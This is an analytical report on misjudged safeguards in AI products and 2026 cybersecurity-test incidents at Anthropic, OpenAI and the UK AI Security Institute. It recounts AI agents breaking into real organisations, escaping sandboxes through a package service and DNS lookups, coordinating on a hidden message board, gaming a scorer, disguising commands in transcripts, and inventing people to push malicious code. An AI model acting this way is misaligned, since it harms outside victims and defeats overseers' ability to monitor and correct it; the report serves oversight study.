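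About 90% of McDonald's franchisees recruit through McHire, a website where applicants chat with a bot called Olivia, made by Paradox.ai. On June 30, 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry told Paradox.ai and McDonald's that they had logged in to an old test account with the username and password "123456". As they explain in *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, a post on Carroll's website, a second flaw then let them see other applicants' records, including names, email addresses and phone numbers.

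Paradox.ai announced in February 2019 that it had passed two respected security audits, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II, and it commissioned penetration tests every year, according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2025). A buyer who checked these credentials would have concluded that nobody could get in with one of the world's best-known weak passwords.

According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Paradox.ai set up the test account in 2019, so it was open for about six years. Paradox.ai's own statement, *Responsible Security Update* (2025), says the company had since tightened its password rules but had never updated this account. It adds that nobody had logged in since 2019, that the company should have closed the account, and that none of its penetration tests had found the second flaw. An employee who believed Paradox.ai had strict password rules would have been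 right, but the rules did not cover every account.

When Krebs on Security asked Paradox.ai how it had passed its audits, the company replied that in 2019 it had not held its contractors to its internal standards. The certificates therefore covered less than a customer would have guessed. The auditors may not be to blame for missing this account, since they had finished by February 2019 and the account may not have existed yet, but the later penetration testers have less excuse.

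Paradox.ai replied quickly and fairly openly. The password stopped working within two hours of the researchers' email, and by the following evening the company had confirmed it had fixed both problems. It took responsibility, announced a reward scheme for people who report flaws, and published an address for its security team. Carroll and Curry had found no such address, only reassurance on the company's security page, and had resorted to emailing staff more or less at random.

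Paradox.ai called the incident isolated. Krebs on Security then found that malware had stolen hundreds of mostly weak or reused passwords from a Paradox.ai developer in June 2025, including one the developer had at some point used for the accounts of several large customers. The company replied that few of the passwords still worked and that since 2020 it had required a stronger login with a second form of identification. The stolen passwords are some reason to think the test account was part of a wider weakness, although the stronger login may have prevented the worst damage.

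### Access to Claude Mythos through a contractor

Anthropic considered its Claude Mythos model so good at finding security flaws that in April 2026 it gave access to only about 40 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, to let them strengthen their systems first. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it.

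Anthropic's contractors had access to some of its systems, so the approved list did not fully determine who could use Mythos, though a company on the list would have assumed it did. One member of the group that used Mythos without authorization worked for a contractor. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the group combined this contractor access with information that hackers had taken from Mercor, which supplies AI training services. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the Mercor breach to a compromised open-source tool. To verify the restriction, a buyer would have had to examine Anthropic's suppliers and their suppliers.

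The group had access from the announcement, earlier in April, until at least April 21, when Bloomberg reported on it. Anthropic said it was investigating access through one supplier's systems and had no evidence that the access had gone beyond them or affected its own core systems, The Next Web reported. The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless jobs such as building websites, though Tom's Hardware suggests this was to avoid Anthropic's notice.

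It is unclear whether anyone at Anthropic held a false belief. The company may have thought its access restriction was secure, or it may have known that contractors weakened it and released the model anyway. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. This was easy to say after the leak, but Anthropic could have estimated the number of people with access beforehand, and a dated estimate would help establish what the company believed.

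### Ordinary failures and the sampling problem

The harm in these three disclosures came from a database with no password, an old account with a very weak one, and a contractor's overly broad access, rather than from an AI model behaving badly. Carroll and Curry tried to manipulate McHire's chatbot with hidden instructions but failed, apparently because it was limited to prepared replies. Wiz concludes that the immediate dangers in AI products often come from the infrastructure around the model.

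That supports the idea that people misjudge the engineering more than the AI. But security researchers are trained to look for open databases and weak passwords, and they can prove they have found one within an hour. Showing that a model is inclined to do something harmful takes far longer, so disclosures would contain more ordinary security failures even if the two problems were equally common.

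Disclosures, like accident inquiries, can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Wiz chose DeepSeek because it was in the news, and Carroll and Curry looked into McHire after reading complaints that its bot talked nonsense. Researchers also rarely publish a report when they examine a product and find nothing.

Counting incidents doesn't solve this problem. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of their 30 agents, including Claude Code, which had the most complete safety information, and Manus, which had almost none. Popular products attract more people looking for flaws, and a company with a good reporting scheme will hear about more of them. A product with no known incidents may be safe, or nobody may have looked for flaws in it.

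### Protections that outsiders miss

Outsiders can also underestimate how well a product is protected. In October 2026, researchers from a company called Cathedral used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). A reader of that headline could easily conclude that nobody at Anthropic had noticed and that the intruders could have taken anything.

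Anthropic disputes both conclusions. According to AiSeek's news summary *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic says that its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed off the access the same day. The researchers saw meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and internal messages, but not customers' conversations with Claude, source code or the models themselves. If Anthropic's account is right, at least one safeguard that outsiders could not see was working. But Anthropic has an interest in saying so, and its account leaves open how much of the activity its monitoring missed.

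The McHire case became known as a leak of 64 million job applications. That figure apparently comes from the running number on the researchers' own test application, about 64.2 million, so it is a count of chats, not people. Paradox.ai maintains that most of the chat records contained no personal information, that Social Security numbers stayed protected, and that Carroll and Curry viewed the details of only five candidates. But five is only the number the researchers chose to view, and a thief would have viewed more. The number of people whose details were exposed is somewhere between five and 64 million, and neither Paradox.ai nor the researchers have published it.

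Companies also keep some protections partly confidential. HubSpot had an outside firm try to break into Breeze but published neither the methods nor the results. An analyst can most reasonably treat Breeze as tested, with results unknown to outsiders. Treating it as untested because no results were published would be wrong, and giving it full credit for the test would mean relying on a result that no outsider has seen.

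Safeguards that a company adds later cause a similar error, because they can make an assessment out of date in a day. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic introduced a system that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the AI provider doesn't keep some business customers' conversations. Anyone relying on an assessment from August would underrate the protection for customers who use the new system. A buyer who assumed before September that Anthropic's monitoring covered every customer equally may have been overrating it.

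OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands on its user's computer, shows how people can both underestimate and overestimate the engineering of the same product. Eykholt and colleagues examined its code in February 2026 and found that its developers had steadily added defences, including lists of approved users, sandboxes for tools and browsers, and scans of add-ons for malicious code. A critic who remembered only the early versions would have missed these. But the main session, in which the assistant does much of its work, still ran outside the sandbox by default. The developers had also advertised mathematical proofs that parts of the system were secure, but the files containing those proofs were no longer available. The permission rules had become so complicated that users could switch off a protection by accident, and an automated check would not detect the mistake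 because the rule they had written was valid, even if it wasn't the one they meant.

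## The 2026 testing incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute each disclosed that AI agents had targeted real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Unlike most audits and security disclosures, these accounts record some of what a company's own staff believed. They also record which safeguards were actually running. The organisations whose tests went wrong wrote most of the accounts afterwards, so the accounts may be too favourable to them.

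The tests measured how well a model could break into computers, which helps its developer decide what safeguards to add before release. Classifiers would block much of that activity, so testers commonly switch them off. The sandbox is then the main safeguard keeping agents away from other people's systems.

### An open connection that nobody knew about

Anthropic's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a practice network and find a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside testing company, built the practice networks. In the prompt, Anthropic told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration allowed the machines to reach the internet. Anthropic attributes the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

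The earliest incident dates from April, and neither company knew about the open connection until late July. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from a test, and two days later Anthropic began searching its records for anything similar. It found signs of internet access that day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. Out of 141,006 runs, it identified six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six had hit the same organisation, so there were three incidents in total. Anthropic notified the victims on July 27, and the two it reached had not noticed the break-ins.

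In the most serious incident, the exercise's fictional target shared its name with a real website. The model took login credentials from the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Anthropic later ran a much wider search, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. Four incidents are now known, all from tests that the same partner built.

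The prompt is good evidence of what the testers believed, because someone wrote it before anything went wrong. It isn't conclusive, since test prompts often include fiction and a tester might tell a model it was offline to see how it behaved. But Anthropic's reaction fits much better with not knowing the connection was open. The company stopped every test on the day it found the evidence, which it would have had no reason to do if it had knowingly left the connection open.

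The reaction also suggests that the belief had affected Anthropic's decisions. Anthropic had deliberately left off the classifiers, which it calls "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". It accepted one gap because it was mistaken about another. (Anthropic wrote that sentence after the incidents, which makes it weaker evidence.)

An error about the sandbox matters more when the other safeguards are off. In the earlier example of the small firm, three safeguards each catch 90% of dangerous actions. If the manager knowingly turns off the classifier and the monitoring, the sandbox alone should let through 10%, but if the sandbox is open, everything gets through. The manager's estimate is too low by a factor of ten, as it was when the classifier was missing and the share rose from 0.1% to 1%. The share is now 90 percentage points higher than the manager expects, instead of 0.9.

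### Why the open connection lasted from April to July

Of the four questions about a safeguard, Irregular's network isolation failed on existence and Anthropic's monitoring failed on coverage. Anthropic admitted in August that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It watched some high-risk tests live, but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts.

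A sample could easily miss harmful runs this rare. If Anthropic had reviewed one run in ten, the chance of including at least one of the six harmful runs would have been 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. At one run in a hundred, it would have been about 6%. A reviewer looking for harmless signs of a live connection might have had a better chance of finding the problem, because those signs could have appeared in more runs.

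The wrong setting may have been an ordinary mistake. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that Irregular said it had "unintentionally" given the models internet access. But that doesn't explain why nobody caught the mistake for three months. Anthropic concedes that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests would have helped. One would expect two companies that took the isolation for granted to skip those checks, though a company in a hurry might have skipped them too.

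Irregular, which built the environment, was just as mistaken about it as Anthropic, which relied on it, so asking Irregular would not have corrected Anthropic's belief. MacKenzie's certainty trough predicts that the builder would have had more doubts than the user. The case instead fits Lahsen's objection that builders can be poor judges of their own work.

Irregular's customers could not have corrected one another either. On July 29, Irregular told OpenAI that a misconfiguration had also let OpenAI's models onto the internet during tests that were supposed to be isolated. According to OpenAI (2026), the models' instructions had given them the same false impression, and one model broke into a real website whose name matched a fictional target. Irregular also told OpenAI of related incidents at other AI developers. If these companies had discussed their tests in June, each would probably have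 described its own as isolated, and their agreement would have seemed to confirm it.

In early April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to harden its defences and moved about 150 product engineers into security, reliability and privacy work. An employee who knew about this had good reason to think Anthropic's protections were improving, but the improvements to its own systems did not extend to its partners' tests.

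Anthropic, like Irregular, made configuration mistakes. When it ran automated monitors over recent tests in its own sandboxes, it found various misconfigurations that models had used. None had led to a break-in elsewhere, so they would probably have stayed unknown without the search.

More careful models would also have done less damage. Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's oldest model in these tests, recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and kept going. The newest, an internal research model, stopped once it worked out that it had broken into a real company. Still, the models used only basic techniques, and Anthropic found no sign that they had deliberately tried to escape. If the connection had been closed, as the testers thought it was, these attacks would almost certainly not have reached anyone.

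The false belief also weakened the models' caution, which was one of the few protections left. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. It took the year on the system clock, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. Anthropic had told it in the prompt that nothing outside was real. A single mistake by the testers therefore both opened the sandbox and gave the model a reason not to hold back.

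### Ten weeks of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had to escape a sandbox. They had no direct internet access, but they could install software from Artifactory, an internally hosted package service that could fetch packages from the internet. In ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test at the centre of the incident, an agent has to exploit a known weakness in a piece of software. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on August 26.

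| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Left a first message for other agents in the package service | — |
| Late May | Reached the internet through the service | One team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator rights over the service | Responders investigated an alert; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
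| July 4–5 | Overloaded the service until it crashed | Opened a security incident and took the service offline |
| July 7 | — | Resumed cybersecurity tests |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | — |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform | — |
| July 17 | — | Contacted Hugging Face, which had announced an intrusion the day before |
| July 19 | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | Received an alert and began the investigation that exposed the agents |

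Sixty-eight days passed between the first message and the alert that exposed the agents. For much of that time, someone at OpenAI knew part of what was happening. The team that noticed the activity in late May saw both the messages and the internet access. On June 27, responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the package service as a message board. But OpenAI says the board's existence was not apparent to the leaders who handled the incident on July 5.

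The monitoring therefore worked on June 27, but the response failed. The on-call staff had evidence of odd behaviour and let the test continue, which looks more like accepting a risk than being unaware of it. They may have expected the sandbox to contain the agents. The leaders in July had less information, much as users of a technology never hear its builders' doubts. It would be accurate to say "OpenAI knew" only of the on-call staff, not of the people who approved the repairs.

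The July 7 restart is the OpenAI decision most likely to have rested on a false belief. Staff had removed a shared login, blocked the flaw that gave agents administrator rights and rebuilt the service. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses failed, so anyone who checked that day would have seen the repair working. Agents reached the internet again at 12:06 a.m. on July 8. Like AECL's replacement of a switch on the Therac-25, the repair left in place the fault that did the later damage, although OpenAI had at least fixed real flaws.

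OpenAI may have restarted the tests because it trusted the repair, but this is an inference. The service had crashed, and researchers needed it running again regardless of how secure they thought it was. A note from July 6 or 7 on the remaining risk would help establish whether OpenAI trusted the repair.

It is easier to establish that OpenAI did not know at first that its agents had carried out the break-in. It contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer worried about its own data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, observes that OpenAI learned of its agents' role only about a week after the break-in. It made the connection on July 20, when it found Hugging Face logins among the agents' files and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those logins.

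### Safeguards that OpenAI had but did not run

OpenAI already had safeguards that might have stopped the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists several that protect customers but were not used in these tests, including classifiers, standing instructions to the model, and a second model that reviews risky actions. In experiments after the incident, ChatGPT's instructions and software setup reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure, in some cases more than 100-fold. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried it on.

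The testers had left such protections off on purpose, so in this part of the case they knowingly accepted the risk. As at Anthropic, that decision was reasonable only if the sandbox held.

That does not as easily explain why OpenAI's reasoning monitors were not running on these tests. Before the incident, they covered many of OpenAI's major training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents. Unlike a classifier that blocks attacks, a monitor that only watches would not have lowered the models' scores.

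OpenAI says it had historically focused this monitoring on coding work rather than research. Whoever set up the monitors presumably knew where they ran, but people elsewhere in the company could easily have heard that OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning and assumed that this included the most dangerous tests. OpenAI's account doesn't establish whether anyone did, so the missing monitors are much better evidence of a gap in coverage than of a false belief about it.

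OpenAI calculates that the monitoring it had in late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The breach began on July 11, so the alert would have come by July 10, at least nine days before the one that exposed the agents. But by late August OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to make the monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, so the version that existed in July might have done worse. Somebody would also have had to act on the alert, and on-call staff had failed to act on one on June 27.

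The remaining safeguard was the sandbox, which OpenAI says it had "tested and validated". The agents got through by combining previously unknown flaws in the package service. The sandbox existed and covered these tests, so the failure was in its effectiveness. Much of the error lay in misjudging the AI, because OpenAI had designed its controls around the threat as it then understood it, and the same sandbox might well have held a weaker model.

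Some of the error was about the engineering, though. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) explained that the test environment gave the models no direct internet access. However, the agents could still reach a package service that had its own route to the internet. An engineer who had set up that service would have known this, but a manager who had heard only that the tests ran in isolation would have imagined a simpler and more reassuring setup.

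### More than a thousand agents working together

Most of the agents were also meant to be isolated from each other, but the package service let them bypass that separation without exploiting an unknown flaw. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login so that they could install software, and the same login let them leave files for one another. A test with two accounts and a text file would have revealed the problem. Ordinary software lacked a safeguard on one particular route, which can be explained without assuming that anyone misjudged AI.

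METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation at OpenAI's invitation with a researcher from Redwood Research. The investigators looked mainly at July 7 to 13 and did not check OpenAI's own report. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. Roughly 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

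The separation mattered because an agent that found a way out could otherwise share it with the others. If 10,000 agents each have a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out and cannot communicate, about one escapes on average, but if they can communicate, hundreds may follow the first. A safety estimate based on how often a single agent escapes would be badly wrong for a group that can communicate, because it treats the runs as independent. On July 10 one agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face logins and posted them on the board, so every later reader could skip the search.

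Many agents turned to the board because the test was difficult. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. Those 198 tasks are 22% of the test but made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Most of the agents could already get the right answers by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, in case it checked how they had got the answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the agents were also wrong about a safeguard, but in the opposite direction to the testers.

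The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent made one command look like another at least once, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors and scorers ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different records. If METR's finding also applies to the logs reviewers use, a company that relies on reading transcripts after a test has less protection than it thinks.

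Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, later described five things she had been very wrong about when she started. She expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately, not 1,200 that had found each other. She had heard that agents left notes for one another but thought this might be a garbled account of something more innocent. She assumed they wanted to steal the test's answers. She also did not expect agents to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, or to go to such lengths to alter their transcripts.

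All five mistakes were about what the agents did, and none was a false belief that a safeguard existed. What Cotra learned also made her more worried. She wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Her judgment of the risk changed a great deal without her correcting her view of the safeguards, which supports the rival explanation that people mainly misjudge the AI.

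Cotra's list is a weaker guide to how often experts misjudge safeguards. The investigators' remit covered the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's repairs or its handling of the incident, so mistakes about safeguards had less chance to come up. The first two mistakes on the list are also easier to make if one assumes that agents in separate sandboxes can't reach each other, although Cotra did not put it that way.

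OpenAI has added to its account of the summer since August. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that the company delayed disclosing another case, in which a model had turned a wiki into a message board for agents. By late September, OpenAI had acknowledged dozens more incidents. Its August timeline may therefore omit other early signs that someone noticed.

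### A test with the internet on by choice

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. In late July it ran one cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took action against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

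In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. The project's human maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on someone being vigilant.

AISI knowingly gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it asked for the developers' classifiers to be off. No sandbox failed, and none of the agents tried to break into AISI's own systems. This is the clearest case of acceptance among the summer's incidents, because AISI chose the settings, understood them and ran the tests.

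AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. This resembles the normalisation of deviance, since a long run of harmless tests must have made the arrangement look safe. But the engineers Vaughan studied kept widening what they would accept, and AISI kept the same standard as the models became more capable.

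AISI was also relying on the models' training to keep them within bounds. The instructions named the practice networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but according to OpenAI's August 4 account, they did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training, which teaches them to behave as their developers intend, needed to be told. The same error can be described as overestimating a safeguard's effectiveness, if we count that training as a safeguard, or as misjudging the AI, if we count it as part of the model.

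Some of the agents faced a task that seemed impossible, as at OpenAI. A mistake in the instructions led them to believe that no permitted solution existed. Other agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed, so the mistake doesn't explain all of the misbehavior.

AISI responded much better than OpenAI had in June. Its security team spotted unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of July 28, and within about an hour it had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the unwanted activity had begun on July 25. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had nothing designed to watch this kind of test as it ran.

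### OpenAI's escape in September

OpenAI announced tighter controls on August 18, but one of its agents escaped again on September 20. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the agent was working on an information-search task without permission to use the internet. It found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used the resolver to send questions to a public chatbot.

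OpenAI called this "a gap in our controls over network restrictions". The restrictions blocked ordinary connections but missed a less obvious one. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) similarly traces the escape to a gap in the filtering of those address lookups. This failure is more like Irregular's open connection than the chain of unknown flaws in July.

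Before this escape, OpenAI wrote in its August report that technical controls prevented high-risk or untrusted workloads from having "direct or transitive Internet access". Transitive access means getting online through another service, which is what the agent did. The statement may not have applied to this agent, because OpenAI was still extending the new controls and may not have classed an information search as high-risk. If it did apply, OpenAI held a specific false belief about a safeguard only weeks after an incident had taught it to look for this kind of gap.

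OpenAI is unlikely to have knowingly accepted the September gap. It had just spent weeks closing routes to the internet, and once it knew about this one, it stopped all use of its most capable models until it could strengthen its systems. Anthropic's decision to halt its tests in July is similar evidence, because the company judged the activity too risky to continue as soon as it learned that a protection was missing.

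Monitoring was much faster by September. In July, the alert that exposed the agents came 11 days after they returned to the internet. In September, monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). An automatic shutdown should then have ended the run, but it failed, and the model continued for another two and a half hours. In August, OpenAI had told staff who received its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If that rule covered this alert, staff should have paused the run about two hours before it ended.

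## Company risk ratings and what outside reviewers made of them

The 2026 test incidents are better evidence of what testers believed about their sandboxes than of how those beliefs affected risk estimates. Anthropic's risk reports bear more directly on the estimates. In these reports, the company publishes its assessment of the catastrophic risk from its own models, giving its reasons and a rating such as "very low" or "low" for each kind of danger. In August 2026, Anthropic changed an earlier rating after learning that a safeguard had not been running.

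Anthropic tried out the format in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but "not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that helped cause a later catastrophe. The first full report followed in February 2026. The second, at 186 pages, came out on August 14 and covers the period up to July 15.

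### How eight claims become one rating

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers misaligned models, models that automate research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Its argument about misalignment is the most formal. Zvi Mowshowitz's essay *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes the definition, under which a model's processing is misaligned if it could affect the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's written principles for the model. Honest mistakes don't count as misalignment. The dangers Anthropic has in mind include models that copy themselves out of the company, plant hidden flaws in code to help later models, or deliberately do poor work on safety research.

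Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds. Some is known. Some may be unknown and pervasive, which means it would appear across many situations. The rest may be unknown and context-dependent, appearing only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. (Mowshowitz points out that one such condition could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it.) For each kind,

risk = chance that it occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm that nothing prevents.

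The total is the sum of the three. The last factor accounts for safeguards. Anthropic supports the formula with eight claims, paraphrased here, but does not put numbers into it.

| Claim | Mainly about |
|---|---|
| 1. Models probably lack strong covert capabilities | Capability |
| 2. Known misalignment will do little harm | Alignment |
| 3. Severe, pervasive, unknown misalignment is very unlikely | Alignment |
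| 4. Severe, context-dependent, unknown misalignment will do little harm | Alignment |
| 5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Safeguards |
| 6. They are somewhat likely to prevent one from pervasive misalignment | Safeguards |
| 7. The list of threats is good enough | Completeness |
| 8. The risk from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose is low | Human attackers |

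An invented example shows how much a mistake about safeguards can matter. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of having a context-dependent fault, the fault would do 100 units of harm, and monitoring would prevent 90% of that harm. The expected harm is 0.02 × 100 × 0.1 = 0.2 units. If the monitoring covers only half of the company's agents, it prevents 45% of the harm, and the expected harm is 0.02 × 100 × 0.55 = 1.1 units, more than five times as much.

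The factors also depend on one another. A covert capability is an ability to do something harmful without revealing it, for example by planning it without writing the plan down. A model with strong covert capabilities could evade monitoring and also hide a fault from the tests meant to find it. If that made the fault three times as likely to survive testing, the expected harm in the example would rise to 0.06 × 100 × 0.55 = 3.3 units. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if its first claim were false. Its confidence in its monitoring therefore depends partly on what it believes its models cannot yet do.

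Mowshowitz is sceptical of the fifth claim. The argument for it is roughly that a model would have to think about a serious attack many times to succeed even once, so monitoring would catch it at least once. Mowshowitz doubts that the dangerous kind of misbehaviour would stand out from the milder kinds the company already sees and tolerates. Mowshowitz also asks, "So, are you sure you would notice?", and points to the 141,006 test runs with an unintended internet connection, which Anthropic found only when it went back through its records.

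### Eleven months without classifiers

The clearest link between a missing safeguard and a rating concerns biological weapons. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in their use that the August report disclosed. Anthropic released its first models with these classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not cover anyone on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers.

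About 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges, or about 2,700 per person. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors had no screening that could have stopped someone trying to make a weapon.

The classifiers existed but didn't cover the affected conversations, because a flag that Anthropic meant only for internal use turned off both blocking and logging. The flag worked like the settings file in the small firm described earlier, where a single wrong file could disable three layers at once. Anyone who trusted the logs to reveal a classifier failure would have found nothing, because these conversations were never logged.

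Anthropic rated the risk very low in its February report, published while the gap was still open. It now concedes that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface" and has corrected the rating to low. The Next Web does not explain how Anthropic found the gap.

This correction isolates the effect of the safeguard unusually well. A later rating can rise because the models have improved, but here Anthropic changed its rating of the same models over the same period because it had learned more about its own protections. The correction also suggests that the company had not knowingly accepted the gap. If it had, the people who wrote the report would already have included the gap in their rating, though whoever set the flag may have known what it did.

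Whether the authors held a definite false belief is less clear. They may have assumed that the classifiers ran everywhere, or never thought about the platforms. In the second case, they would have confidently said "yes" if asked whether the classifiers were on, but only because they were picturing the public product. Either way, the rating relied on coverage that did not exist. The size of the correction is also unclear from the labels alone, because "very low" and "low" could be close together or a factor of ten apart.

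Anthropic later had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message people sent during the gap. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations contained information that might have had both harmful and legitimate uses. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

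That conclusion is plausible, but the check had one important weakness. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That person's conversations would have been among the 378 red-teaming conversations flagged as high-risk, and staff read only about 8% of those. If five of the 378 had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about 66% of the time.

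The gap also led Anthropic to write of "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that a company is careful and has such a gap on 10% of its platforms, and a 20% chance that it is careless and has one on 40%. The chance that any given platform has a gap is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 16%. If the analyst finds a gap on one platform, the two possibilities become equally likely, because 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2 × 0.4. The chance of a gap on the next platform rises to 25%, and stays there even if the company repairs the first gap.

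Anthropic had a second failure on the same platforms, which its own monitoring had not flagged. It learned of the failure through an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. The flaw was open for several weeks, and for about two of them the key gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. This may be the contractor access that Bloomberg reported that April. Anthropic contained the failure within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took the model itself or customers' data.

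### Agents outside the monitoring

The August report also describes an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic's February report had listed automatic monitoring of staff's use of Claude Code among its safeguards, along with security monitoring and checks on proposed code changes. Its readers would therefore have had reason to count monitoring as a protection against this.

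The misalignment rating, the one relevant to the unmonitored agents, rose from very low in February to low in August, but Anthropic attributes the rise to other events. The classifier gap is therefore much stronger evidence than these agents that discovering a missing safeguard changed a rating. The agents are evidence that a company can monitor many of its agents and still miss some of those with the most sensitive access. The people who launched them may have known they were unmonitored.

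The same part of the report also discloses that Anthropic had repeatedly exposed its models' written reasoning to grading during training. This rewards a model for reasoning that looks good to the grader, so the model can learn to leave out incriminating thoughts. If it does, the monitor that reads the reasoning becomes less effective, even though an engineer checking the monitor's configuration would find nothing wrong.

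### Why misalignment went from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic attributes the higher misalignment rating to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". It says its arguments probably still support "very low", but that it chose "low" because it had become less certain. It does not say that any of the eight claims proved false.

Greater capability therefore played little part in the official explanation. The August report does cover stronger models than the February one, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" that Anthropic describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. If growing capability had been the main reason, Anthropic would probably have cited these models rather than the incidents.

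It is harder to separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the models' behaviour. In its August 31 account of the incidents, Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems (motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task). The first is a mistake about a safeguard, and the other two are about the AI. The stated reason for the higher rating includes the phrase "model behavior", which suggests the AI was a factor. But the models' behaviour could harm outsiders only because the connection was open, and Anthropic remained unaware of it because its monitoring had not covered those tests. Both kinds of error seem to have contributed, and probably nobody outside the company can measure how much each did.

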